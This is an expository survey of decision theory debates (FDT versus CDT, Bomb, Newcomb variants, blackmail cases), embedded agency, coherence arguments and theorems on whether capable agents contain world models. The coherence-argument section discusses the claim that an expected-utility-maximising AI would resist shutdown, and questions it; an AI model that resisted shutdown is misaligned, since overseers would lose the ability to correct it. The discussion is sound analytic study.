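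Logical induction doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, either. A trader can bet that the agent will get $10 if it takes the $10, but everyone gets their stake back if the agent takes the $5. So if the agent starts out thinking the $10 is worthless and never takes it, nobody can profit from its mistake. In one version of Demski's Troll Bridge, the agent uses logical induction and sometimes acts at random, and the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random.

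### What remained open

*Embedded Agency* collected these difficulties. A real agent is part of its environment, but standard theories treat it like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and affects it only by pressing buttons. A real agent is also smaller than the world it has to model, so it can't hold a complete description of that world, and it is made of parts that others can copy or alter. Demski and Garrabrant described four groups of problems that result, and left all of them open: making decisions, modelling the world, building trustworthy successors and keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. On decisions, they had no general account of what an agent with access to its own source code should suppose would happen if it took an action that it won't take.

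A newer problem for UDT was that an updateless agent should choose its policy using its earliest beliefs, before seeing any evidence, but a logical inductor's earliest beliefs about mathematics may be absurd. If the agent waits for them to improve, it updates on some logical facts and may lose the advantages of not updating. Nobody has found a principled way to decide when it should stop learning and choose. Dai himself wrote in 2023 that UDT had made decision theory more puzzling than ever.

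MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024, and the work is now spread across independent researchers, universities and a few companies. Some philosophers have taken up the logical side. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* compares FDT with a version of CDT that uses *imaging*. On a standard reading of imaging, an agent who considers an act moves the probability of each possible world to the most similar world in which she performs it. An FDT agent would need the most similar world in which her function returns a different output from its actual one, but there is no such possible world.

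In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google published a theory of learning agents that predict their own future actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about other agents that run similar programs, which allows forms of cooperation unavailable to agents that think of themselves as separate from their environment. The theory is progress on embedded agents, but its approach is closer to EDT than to FDT. It doesn't provide the diagrams of subjunctive dependence that Yudkowsky and Soares asked for, and their largest open problem still appears to be unsolved as of 2026.

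Others have tried to keep these theories' advice without the impossible suppositions. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes that a person who pays the motorist is cooperating with her past self, and that this is a consideration separate from decision theory. On that view, she can agree with the causal theorist about what paying will bring her and still pay.

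## The dispute from 2018 over what functional decision theory judges

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal. He recommended another round of major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. In 2018 he published his objections on his blog, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He distinguishes what it is rational to do when facing a choice from what kind of agent it would be best for an engineer to build.

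### Blackmail and the engineer

Schwarz imagines a man with a secret that would ruin him if it came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting how people react, and the man is certain he will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT he should refuse, because if his decision function returned "refuse", she probably wouldn't have approached him. Schwarz thinks he would be insane not to pay, because she has already approached him and nothing he chooses now will change that. Schwarz admits this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

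Whether FDT requires refusal depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and also, by mistake, a fraction $q$ of those who would refuse. Refusers then lose $1{,}000{,}000q$ dollars on average and payers lose 1 dollar, so refusing is the better policy only if she mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse.

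Both sides can therefore claim that their agents do better. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse lose everything. Among all the people the blackmailer considers blackmailing, refusers do better if she predicts accurately enough. Schwarz accepts that the second comparison makes sense as long as the effects come from the agent's own dispositions, but he thinks it answers the engineer's question. When a reader defended FDT by its average results, Schwarz replied that a somewhat better test is how a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however they came about, though he said he couldn't prove this.

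An FDT agent must also consider effects that don't come from his own dispositions. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So according to FDT, he should have children. A follower of CDT in his position has none and is much happier. An engineer designing only the son would choose CDT, but one designing the whole family might not, because a line of CDT agents would end with the first man who faced this choice.

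Schwarz's alternative is to keep CDT and change what the agent wants. In his version of the twins' game, each prisoner gets 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. A selfish prisoner does better by confessing, whatever her twin does. But if she cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, she wants the smallest total:

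| | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1 + 1 = 2 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Confess | 0 + 10 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

Silence is now never worse and sometimes better, so a causal agent with these goals has reason to stay silent. Similarly, a man who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have produced cooperative people in this way.

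A caring causal agent and a selfish FDT agent behave the same way in the twins' game. They would behave differently with a stranger whose choice didn't depend on theirs, since only the selfish agent would confess. Schwarz acknowledges that caring about others doesn't make a causal agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks this hardly matters because such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. That seems right for people, but less clearly so for computer programs, which someone can copy and run in advance.

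### Varying the act or the theory

The idea of judging decision theories by their success is older than FDT. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) finds it in David Gauthier's 1986 work and several later theories, and tries to provide a method for it. On his view, a decision theorist should work like a pharmacologist, who varies one thing, controls for the rest and observes the effect. The decision theorist's experiments are thought experiments, so their results follow from the description of the problem.

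Greene uses James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem. On Monday a psychologist offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse. One experiment varies the act. Whatever is already in the account, people who accept end up $1,000 richer than if they had refused. Another experiment varies the theory people use to decide, and the psychologist predicts accordingly. Those whose theory recommends refusing tend to get $1,000,000, while those whose theory recommends accepting tend to get $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, because the way a person decides influences the prediction. Greene concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers who think causally disagree about which thing to vary, not about how to define expected utility.

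Even if that describes the disagreement well, it doesn't settle it. Medical researchers can measure the effect of taking a pill or of a doctor's advice to take it, and which they should measure depends on what they want to know. A woman who meets the psychologist on Monday wants to know whether to take the banknote, and it is too late for her to choose how she was disposed to decide on Friday.

Greene also appeals to Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two strangers in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either word, so they would choose at random and win half the time, but a large majority say "heads". If 85 per cent do, two strangers will match with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$. Schelling held that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever its rationale.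 But if most people say "heads", saying "heads" is also the best act for each player, so the example doesn't help with cases where the best rule requires an act that is worse for the agent at the time.

Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2024 that an appeal to "winning" doesn't select a norm. One difficulty is that adding up winnings requires first deciding which problems to include and how likely each one is. It also requires deciding whether to start counting before or after the agent sees what is in the boxes, and causal theorists and defenders of FDT disagree about that.

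### A standard for chess and a way to play it

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, found it unclear whether FDT is supposed to assess acts, agents, decision procedures or the outputs of decision procedures. He uses chess to show why this matters. The standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who relies on that standard alone won't do very well. She should follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. She still loses if her opponent checkmates her, even if she has followed them all.

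MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that agents who follow FDT get more utility over their lives. On that reading, FDT is a proposal about the best decision procedure, and an act is right if it conforms to that procedure. Philosophers propose CDT and EDT as criteria that judge acts directly, so comparing FDT with them as a rival is odd. MacAskill also thinks none of the three is a serious candidate for the best procedure, because his own brain couldn't handle the calculations. He thinks the best procedure would be much messier and would depend on the agent's computing power and surroundings, as it does for Russell and Subramanian.

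Yudkowsky and Soares argued that it would be great news that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since she would get more of what she wants. MacAskill replied that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope she followed something else. He also said that if she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. A reader objected that she already has the gene or doesn't, so the theory she follows makes no difference. The reader seems to be right, because learning that she follows EDT might be good news about the gene, but following it wouldn't protect her from cancer.

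MacAskill's own proposal is *global expected utility theory*, which judges anything one might evaluate by its expected utility, as global consequentialism judges anything by its consequences. A causal decision theorist can then say that defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the right act but that a person who cooperates is the right sort of person to be. The second claim may be true if, for example, the person will play repeatedly or other players can tell what she is like. MacAskill doesn't think "rational irrationality" is an accurate name for this, because the irrational act and the rational disposition are different things.

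Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that one can also evaluate the output an algorithm gives for a particular input. If changing that output would also change what a predictor's copy of the algorithm does, the best output by MacAskill's own test may be the one FDT recommends. In that case, global expected utility theory can include both FDT's verdicts on outputs and CDT's verdicts on acts. The theory doesn't settle which kind of verdict a person should follow when she asks what she should do.

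### Two calculators

If FDT evaluates the output of an algorithm, there must be a fact about which other things run that algorithm, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that works the same way, except that it shows a minus sign where the first shows none, and none where the first shows one. If the minus sign means "negative" abroad too, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign. If it means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, which we can interpret either way. So even if a predictor simulates an agent, whether the simulation runs the agent's algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

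One reader answered that the relevant interpretation depends on the problem. If a French simulation prints "deux boîtes" and the predictor leaves the box empty as a result, the words play the same role as "two boxes". This seems to resolve the calculator case. But MacAskill also worries that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process can run very many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as an agent's decision function, FDT would require her to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined choosing differently. Demski agreed that a successful account must avoid this, and called it one of the main obstacles to finding one.

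MacAskill also argues that most predictors wouldn't need to run the agent's algorithm. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Under FDT, an agent who meets this predictor should probably take both boxes, although the intuition for taking one was supposed to motivate the theory. Several readers thought that taking both was correct here. If the agent already knows that she is Scottish, her choice gives no further evidence about a prediction based on nationality, so EDT also favours taking both boxes, as in the tickle defence.

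MacAskill makes a related objection about borderline cases. Suppose a lesion influences both people's choices and the contents of the box, and the mechanism that fills the box is gradually made more like a predictor. At some point FDT's verdict will switch from two boxes to one, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Readers replied that choices often switch suddenly, as when a guest comparing two hotels changes her mind once one price rises slightly above the other. The comparison works if dependence on a decision function comes in degrees, since the expected utilities can then change as gradually as the prices do. Nobody can check whether the dependence comes in degrees without an account of what it is.

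### Bomb

In MacAskill's best-known case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. If it took Left, she put nothing there. Her failure rate is 1 in $10^{24}$. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and that there is therefore a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation. (It is unclear what she would do with the $100, but any small loss would serve.)

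Under CDT and EDT, she should take Right. Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her algorithm returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, and there would be no bomb. But in front of the boxes she is choosing between death and losing $100, and MacAskill thinks FDT's verdict violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a principle he thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy. It requires an agent who is certain of her situation and of each act's utility to choose the act with the most utility.

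The calculation is different before the predictor has acted. Suppose the simulation will see a bomb in Left, as the agent does in the story, and let $L$ be the value of her life in dollars. If her policy is to take Left even when there is a bomb, she dies only if the predictor makes a mistake, so her expected loss is $10^{-24}L$. If her policy is to take Right when there is a bomb, she almost certainly loses $100. Taking Left is better if

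$$10^{-24}L < 100, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad L < 10^{26}$$

This threshold is roughly a trillion times the annual output of the world economy.

Bomb is a counterexample only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb, and MacAskill doesn't specify what she sees. As a commenter pointed out, a simulated agent who sees an empty Left box will take it. An agent can then plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. She loses $100 only if the predictor makes a mistake, an expected loss of $10^{-22}$ dollars. That is better than dying in the same rare case, so an updateless agent who sees the bomb also takes Right.

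Demski defends Left in that version. He compares someone who objects to it with a gambler who loses a bet at overwhelmingly favourable odds and then complains that it was a bad bet. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a way to put agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction, and that we should judge agents by how well they deal with that construction. Of every $10^{24}$ agents who would take Left, about one sees a bomb, and the others keep their $100. Demski would treat a problem with just a bomb and a fee, and no predictor, as radically different.

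In a comment on MacAskill's draft, Demski had described the standard as expected utility according to the prior for the decision problem. MacAskill objects that someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, should choose hummus whatever her prior was. Demski answers that the standard applies to policies, which can depend on what the agent learns. Suppose her prior gave a 70 per cent chance that she would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. Always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.7, while choosing whichever she learns she prefers has an expected value of 1. So by her prior she should choose hummus if she learns that she prefers it.

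This answers the objection about sandwiches, but it doesn't explain why the agent should still be guided by the prior when she can see the bomb. The comparison with the gambler is also imperfect, because the gambler has already lost her money, while the agent can still take Right and live.

Guaranteed Payoffs isn't a neutral premise, either. Several readers noted that it implies Parfit's hitchhiker shouldn't pay once she is safely in the city. Another reader described a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't. A good predictor pays her winnings only if he predicts that she would pay her losses. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs won't pay when she loses, so she almost never collects when she wins, while an agent who would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average. A causal theorist can answer as Parfit did, by judging the disposition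 separately from the act.

One reader thought the horror of the example misled people, who judge tiny chances of terrible outcomes badly. Few people would press a button for $100 if it had a 1 in $10^{24}$ chance of burning them to death. The reader suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. If she is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a policy of taking Left loses $10 on average and one of taking Right loses about $100, which makes Left much easier to accept as a policy. But an agent who can see the fine must still choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100, so the disagreement remains.

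Another commenter thought Bomb did reveal a problem for people with ordinary selfish values. If the simulation sees a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so a selfish agent doesn't care which box she takes. If she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right. This argument isn't available in UDT, which assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter saw this as a problem for a theory of how humans should decide, but not for designers of AI systems, who don't need to give those systems selfish values.

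### Criteria called R and procedures called P

Later in 2019, Ben Garfinkel used a notation to separate the questions. $R_{CDT}$ is the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. $P_{CDT}$ is a procedure that produces only decisions that $R_{CDT}$ counts as rational. Someone who believes $R_{CDT}$ needn't run $P_{CDT}$ or build machines that do, because running or building something else may have better effects. Garfinkel also suggested a criterion, $R_{UDT}$, on which an act is rational only if the procedure with the highest expected value over the agent's lifetime would have chosen it. He thought philosophers mainly argue about the Rs, while people in AI safety mainly have the Ps in mind.

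A defender of MIRI's approach replied with three distinctions. An agent can choose a policy because it meets a standard, or happen to meet the standard while trying to do something else. It can follow a rule directly, or follow it by adopting another rule that it expects to work better. A rule can prescribe an output, however the agent reaches it, or the mental steps that lead to the output.

According to this reply, MIRI's researchers care mainly about the criterion, not the mental steps, which is partly why the theory is called functional rather than algorithmic. Bensinger similarly says in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI studies the subject to clear up confusion about matters such as counterfactuals and coordination, not to make sure that AI systems are "decision-theoretic". He regards these confusions as gaps in our understanding of good reasoning.

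The reply answers MacAskill's complaint that FDT is a procedure presented as a criterion. It also says that an FDT agent can cooperate with any agent whose outputs match FDT's in the relevant problems, whatever computations produce them. That claim seems too strong, since under FDT an agent should defect against a lookup table that she knows came from coin tosses, even if its entries match her own outputs.

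### Son-of-CDT

A causal agent that can rewrite its own code may have good reason to replace $P_{CDT}$ with what people call *son-of-CDT*. Suppose an agent rewrites itself on Monday and expects to face two Newcomb problems on Friday. One predictor scanned its code on Sunday, and the other will scan it on Tuesday. The agent can cause the Tuesday predictor to put in the million by rewriting itself to take one box in the second problem. It can't affect Sunday's scan, so it should still take both boxes in the first problem. If both predictors foresee this, the agent gets $1,000 from the first problem and $1,000,000 from the second.

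The MIRI defender considered this an ugly compromise and saw no principled reason to treat correlations differently depending on when they arose. A causal theorist can answer that the date matters because an agent that rewrites itself on Monday can affect what happens on Tuesday but not what happened on Sunday. The defender also imagined ten friends who will each benefit from voting only if the others vote too. The defender claimed that if one of them adopted son-of-CDT on her 20th birthday, she would take account of similarities between the friends that arose after that day, but not before. Garfinkel doubted that she would take account of either. He seems to be right, at least if the others can't tell that she has changed, because her new rule would affect a later copy of her but wouldn't make her friends vote.

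Sometimes an agent's chance to rewrite itself comes too late to help, as in Soares and Fallenstein's *retro blackmail* problem. A researcher has a copy of an AI system's original code and can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. The AI can rewrite itself before he decides, but he predicts from the original code whether it will do so.

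A causal agent reasons that it can't change the code the researcher already has, so rewriting itself won't affect his prediction. If he does release the virus, paying will save it $50 million. The agent therefore has no reason to become one that refuses to pay. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An AI whose original code led it to refuse would probably have kept its money. But this doesn't yet refute $R_{CDT}$, which implies that the AI's designers should have made it refuse if they expected such a researcher to get hold of the code.

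### Whether a criterion may be self-effacing

The MIRI defender objected to CDT because a causal agent would choose to stop using it, and because even son-of-CDT gets less utility than FDT. Garfinkel replied that "agents shouldn't run $P_{CDT}$" implies that $R_{CDT}$ is false only if a true criterion can't be self-effacing. Many utilitarians reject the corresponding premise in ethics. He also questioned the claim about utility, since causal theorists and FDT's defenders measure expected utility differently. By the causal measure, son-of-CDT is by definition the best policy for an agent to adopt.

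Garfinkel agreed that self-effacement is some evidence against $R_{CDT}$, but he gave more weight to the principle that it isn't rational to take a decision that will definitely make things worse, which he called "Don't Make Things Worse". No criterion can satisfy this principle in every case without being self-effacing. In the version of Bomb where the simulation sees a bomb, the best procedure to adopt in advance takes Left. A criterion that approves of taking Left when the bomb is there violates Garfinkel's principle, while one that condemns it is self-effacing, because it recommended adopting a procedure that takes Left.

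To explain his preference, Garfinkel described a version of Bomb in which the transparent box contains either a million dollars or a bomb. He thought it could be rational to take a pill that would turn him into someone who opens the box whatever is in it, because this would make the million much more likely. But he thought it would be deeply irrational to open the box if he then saw a bomb in it. His opponent replied that a general policy of never making things worse itself makes things worse. Garfinkel accepted this, but his intuitions against committing to a policy that will sometimes make things worse were much weaker than his intuitions against an act that makes things worse.

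Another participant asked why there had to be one correct criterion. Perhaps the things people want from a criterion are inconsistent, as Kenneth Arrow proved of some attractive conditions on voting systems. Garfinkel thought it possible that no criterion is correct, but said one could also drop one of the conditions and keep looking. If there is no correct criterion, people can still compare procedures by their results, though they will have to say which results they mean.

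Writers on LessWrong were still citing MacAskill's critique in the summer of 2026, in posts such as *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* and a July proposal to treat the forum's decision theories as "commitment theory".

The choice of criterion may matter less to AI designers. Garfinkel suggested that they should build much the same systems under $R_{CDT}$ as under $R_{UDT}$. By either criterion, a designer should build systems that take one box if predictors will examine them later. A designer who builds both players in a twins' game should make them cooperate, since she causes what both of them do. The criteria differ over what a twin who already exists should do. By CDT, that twin has no reason to commit to cooperating, because her commitment won't affect the other twin.

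Garfinkel allowed that there might be other exceptions. One is the case that a commenter put to Dai, in which two people each write an AI to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. If the two people reason alike, they are themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, so asking what to build doesn't avoid the dispute. Under CDT each should write a program that defects, while under FDT each should write one that cooperates.

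## Theorems on what behaviour implies about internal computation

Philosophers who argue about decision theory usually start from a norm and ask which acts or programs satisfy it. One can also start from an agent that behaves well and ask what it must be computing. In 1981 Ned Block argued that it might be computing almost nothing. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour, and a machine that looks up its next line. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

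Such a table would be enormous. Suppose an agent receives only one bit of information at each step, such as whether a light is on. There are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, possible histories of length 100, and the table needs an entry for each. Russell and Subramanian's computer with 8 megabytes of memory has $2^{26}$ bits. If each entry takes one bit, it can hold a table for all histories of up to 25 steps, because

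$$2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 2^{25} = 2^{26} - 2$$

That leaves two bits for the program that reads the table.

Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out a lookup table, but it can when combined with a limit on memory. An agent that responds correctly after 100 steps and fits into an ordinary computer must exploit some regularity in the correct responses. This conclusion is weak because the regularity may be trivial. If the right response is always "yes", a one-line program can give it after any history. To learn more about an agent's internal computation, theorists have to assume something about what the agent is good at.

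### Coherence arguments

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to become expected utility maximisers, however they were designed. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, so a system that can improve itself has a reason to remove them. Suppose a program will pay 1p to swap coffee for tea, 1p to swap tea for juice and 1p to swap juice for coffee. After three swaps it has its coffee back and is 3p poorer, and a trader can repeat the offers until the program runs out of money. Eliezer Yudkowsky later used similar examples to argue that a sufficiently capable agent will look to us like an expected utility maximiser, since we won't be able to catch it making such mistakes. People often add that a maximiser would resist shutdown, because it can't do much for its goals once it is off.

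Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch, and let $\pi$ be its policy. For any history of the world $h$, define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every act of the robot in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot always gets the maximum of $U$ because $U$ is defined by the robot's policy. If we define $U$ by the policy of the program that keeps swapping drinks, that program always gets the maximum too. The program counts as wasteful only if we assume that it cares about drinks and money rather than the sequence of swaps. Without such an assumption, the claim that an AI maximises a utility function rules out no behaviour and gives no reason to expect the AI to resist shutdown.

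In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems people had cited as proof shows that an agent must either act as an expected utility maximiser or risk ending up with something it considers worse than what it could have had. Many of the theorems assume that the agent can rank any two options.

Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, and still has none when someone adds £10 to the Rome trip. An indifferent agent would then choose Rome for the £10, so this agent isn't indifferent. It could lose £10 by swapping Rome plus £10 for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome alone. It can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After the first swap, it remembers that it gave up Rome plus £10, so it refuses to trade Oslo for Rome alone.

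John Wentworth and David Lorell answered the same year that agents with gaps in their preferences would have reason to fill them. They compared such an agent to a committee whose members each have a veto. Suppose the committee will receive one of two equally likely offers. The first is worth 3 to Ann and −1 to Bob, and the second is worth −1 to Ann and 3 to Bob. Bob would veto the first and Ann would veto the second. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect a gain of $0.5\times3 - 0.5\times1 = 1$. The committee then acts as if it were maximising the sum of their utilities. This is a good answer for agents that resemble committees and can bind themselves in advance, but agents whose gaps have some other source may have no such agreement available.

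These arguments are all about choices. An agent can avoid losing money to traders whether it calculates expected utilities, follows Thornley's rule or reads from a table. Omohundro also made a claim about internal computation, that a self-improving system would want to make its goals explicit. The usual worry about shutdown also seems to depend on the AI representing some outcome internally and selecting acts that lead to it. A utility function can fit an AI's choices even if the AI does neither, as the twitching robot shows. If a program made consistent trade-offs between money, time and safety in thousands of unfamiliar situations, an internal goal would be a natural explanation. But the evidence for that goal would be the variety of the situations and the program's limited memory, not a coherence theorem.

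### Ideal agents and actual ones

Coherence arguments mix a claim about how an ideal agent would choose with a prediction about machines that people will build. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (mattmacdermott, LessWrong, 2023) separates these into two branches of agent foundations. The normative branch tries to work out how to build an ideal agent in principle, and includes decision theory and logical induction. The descriptive branch studies the agents we come across. Its most ambitious aim is to work out a system's goals and model of the world, if it has any, from a description that doesn't mention agency, such as the weights of a neural network or a cellular model of a squirrel.

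One reader pointed to a paper that treats understanding all agents as a much stronger version of understanding how to build one. mattmacdermott wasn't convinced, because building a perfect chess program is a different task from summarising how an arbitrary program plays. Someone could attempt the summary without knowing the rules of chess.

Wentworth's work is the main example of the descriptive branch. In 2021 he proposed a search for *selection theorems*, which specify what kinds of agent come out of a process such as evolution, training or market competition in a wide range of environments. For a simple case, imagine thousands of gamblers who bet again and again, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Someone who stakes everything on heads each time maximises her expected wealth but is ruined at the first tail. In the long run, wealth grows fastest for those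 who stake the fraction $f$ that maximises

$$0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f)$$

which is one fifth. After enough rounds, people who stake about a fifth will own nearly all the money. Some of them may have done the calculus, and others may have copied an aunt. Wentworth wanted theorems that would also reach the inside, for example by showing whether the survivors have a model of the world that is separate from their goals.

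### Good regulators

One apparent theorem of this kind already existed in Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that controls something else, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby called a regulator good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved, roughly, that the simplest good regulator always responds the same way to the same state of the system. Its response is therefore a function of the state, and they called this function a model.

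In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that the function may be trivial, an observation they credit to Wentworth. Suppose the pressure in a water pipe varies and a regulator has to keep the flow steady. A tap that stays closed keeps the flow at zero whatever the pressure, so it is a perfect regulator by Conant and Ashby's measure, but nobody could learn anything about the pressure from it.

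Wentworth's repair, also from 2021, changes the task so that the regulator receives some data and must choose what to store before it learns which of many games it is playing. If the games are varied enough, its memory has to preserve everything in the data that bears on how likely the system's possible states are.

The umbrella problem works as an example. A man hears the forecast in the evening and leaves himself a note, because he will have forgotten it by morning. If getting wet is always 5 times as bad as carrying an umbrella, the note only has to record whether the chance of rain is above 20 per cent. But suppose he won't know until morning how bad it would be to get wet. Then he needs a different note for every forecast. If getting wet turns out to be 6.45 times as bad as carrying the umbrella, he should leave it at home when the forecast is 15 per cent and take it when the forecast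 is 16:

$$0.15\times6.45 = 0.97 < 1 \qquad\qquad 0.16\times6.45 = 1.03 > 1$$

He could leave the forecast out of the note and write "take it if getting wet is more than 6.67 times as bad". Anyone who read this could still work out that the forecast was 15 per cent.

### Changing the environment

Richens and Everitt describe their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. They consider an agent that still chooses well after someone changes its environment, provided it knows what the change was. They allow local changes, which alter a variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. They also allow mixtures of these, in which chance determines which change occurs.

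A simplified case shows how an agent's decisions can reveal a probability. As before, the owner of an umbrella should carry it if the chance of rain is above 0.2. An experimenter tells her that he will make it rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. He raises $q$ step by step, and she starts carrying the umbrella when $q$ reaches 0.1. If she is choosing optimally, the natural chance of rain $p$ must satisfy

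$$0.1 + 0.9p = 0.2$$

so $p$ is about 0.11. Other changes reveal causes. Suppose she leaves the umbrella at home when she hears that a plane has dispersed the clouds, but ignores the news that someone has jammed the barometer at "fair". She is treating the clouds as a cause of rain and the barometer only as a sign of it.

Richens and Everitt prove that in almost all problems of the right kind, an agent's optimal choices after all such changes are enough to recover everything that causally influences its utility, including the probabilities and the causal links. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects the spread of the results but not their average. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the recovered model is approximate and may miss some weak causal links. Conversely, someone with an accurate causal model can work out the best choices after any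 of the changes.

Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. But the theorem requires her to cope with local changes to every variable in the environment, which is far more than anyone expects of a doctor.

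The theorem also covers only decisions that don't influence the parts of the environment that matter to the agent's utility. It applies to deciding whether to take an umbrella, but not to a robot finding its way round a building. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up with "even under mediation" in its title, which suggests that it extends the result to decisions that affect utility by changing the environment.

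### Questioning an agent about its goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent must be competent to some depth $n$, meaning that its chance of achieving any goal of depth $n$ or less is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

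Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door, which opens on 30 per cent of pushes. An experimenter doesn't know this figure and can't look inside the robot, but he can give it goals and watch its first move. He offers it a choice:

- Press a red button, then push the door 100 times. The robot succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times.
- Press a blue button, then push the door 100 times. The robot succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times.

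The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so only its choice of button matters. If $k$ is 0, it should press blue, because the door will almost certainly open at least once. As the experimenter raises $k$, red becomes more attractive. The chance of at most 29 openings is 46 per cent and the chance of at most 30 is 55 per cent, so a perfect robot switches to red when $k$ reaches 30. The experimenter subtracts a half from 30 and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.295. The robot needn't touch the door, because the experimenter gets this estimate from its choice of button.

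He can repeat this for every state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$. If $P$ is the real probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after $a$, and $\hat P$ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that one can always obtain

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each push adds two subgoals (getting to the door and getting the result) and the button adds one, so a goal with 100 pushes has a depth of 201. For a robot that never falls short of the best chance, the bound is then about 0.046. Halving the bound requires about four times the depth.

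The robot doesn't have to be very good. If $\delta$ is 0.5, it may choose a button that gives it only half the chance of success that the other would. As $k$ rises, it must still press red for the first time when $k$ is somewhere between 28 and 32, so the estimate will lie between 0.275 and 0.315. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If a door opened once in 1,000 pushes, the experimenter might conclude from these goals that it never opened.

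The theorem has an exception for agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose a robot's goals concern only what happens immediately after its next action. It needs to know which action is most likely to bring about each result, but not how likely. If pushing a door in the middle is more likely to open it than pushing at the edge, the robot should push in the middle, whether the chances are 30 and 20 per cent or 90 and 80. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can use such an agent's choices to put any limit on the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly.

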